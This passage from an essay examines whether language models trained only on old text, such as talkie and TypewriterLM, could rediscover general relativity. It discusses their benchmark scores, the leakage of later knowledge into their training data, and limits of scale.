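Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly deduce general relativity's consequences from Einstein's assumptions. Induction could not have supplied those assumptions, because there was too little data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, which he did by imagining physical situations, and that language models are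 "structurally incapable" of it without some simulation of the physical world.

The historical part of this argument is stronger than its conclusion. The history shows that Einstein did not get the theory by fitting data, but a model trained on physics books can work from theories and thought experiments as well as measurements. One scientist's route to a discovery also doesn't rule out other routes. Zahavy wrote in January 2026, before the unit-distance disproof, but that result answered a question people had posed, so it was not a jump to new axioms.

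Some experimental evidence supports caution. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, faulty law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan nevertheless called the unit-distance disproof a real conceptual advance because it introduced small new abstractions, even though it drew on ideas already in the literature.

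Failing the test would not show that a model lacks intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it too.

### Models trained on old text

Researchers cannot run the test by instructing a current model to act as if its cutoff were earlier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the question relates to that knowledge only indirectly. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, also found that examples of period prose did not make a modern model write in a consistent period style. After further training on old text, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

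Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis was trained only on data from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. 张 reports that it mostly imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

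Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. This makes success less impressive, because choosing that situation out of everything known at the time was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Anyone who writes prompts for such a test knows the answer and can give it away by choosing which facts to include.

The largest of these models in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its developers tested whether it could write Python programs, though Python was invented some sixty years after its cutoff (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). They showed it examples and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. In one case they gave it a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to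 a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Because talkie can't have recalled a Python program, this is a cleaner case than any a modern model could provide. But the answer differs from the example by one character, and a model that copied examples with small changes would sometimes produce it in 100 attempts. All of talkie's other correct programs were similarly small modifications or single lines.

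The developers also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is closest to the one Hassabis chose. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913*, compares several historical models on hard multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

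| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, but the older models score so close to guessing that they have no realistic chance of arriving at general relativity. Their training data are also poorly suited to the task. TypewriterLM's corpus is in English, while Einstein published mainly in German, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of its tokens.

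Later knowledge gets into the training data even when researchers try to exclude it. Scanned books carry modern library stamps, catalogue notes and new introductions. An earlier version of talkie produced facts about Roosevelt's presidency, and the final version produced some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge and improve talkie's conversation, which brought in modern habits. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by training TypewriterLM on replies made almost entirely from words in the old source text.

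They checked for leaks by measuring the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, much as Zhang and colleagues had used text probabilities to look for memorised GSM8K problems. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. This shows that the cutoffs mostly worked, but an average over thousands of events could miss a single footnote about curved space added after the cutoff, which might be enough to spoil the Einstein test.

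The other obstacle is the amount of training text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 127 times as many tokens as talkie was trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which could not compute 3⁷³ or the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. If a historical model at that level failed to find general relativity, we would learn very little about what GPT-6 Astra or Claude could have done with the same books.
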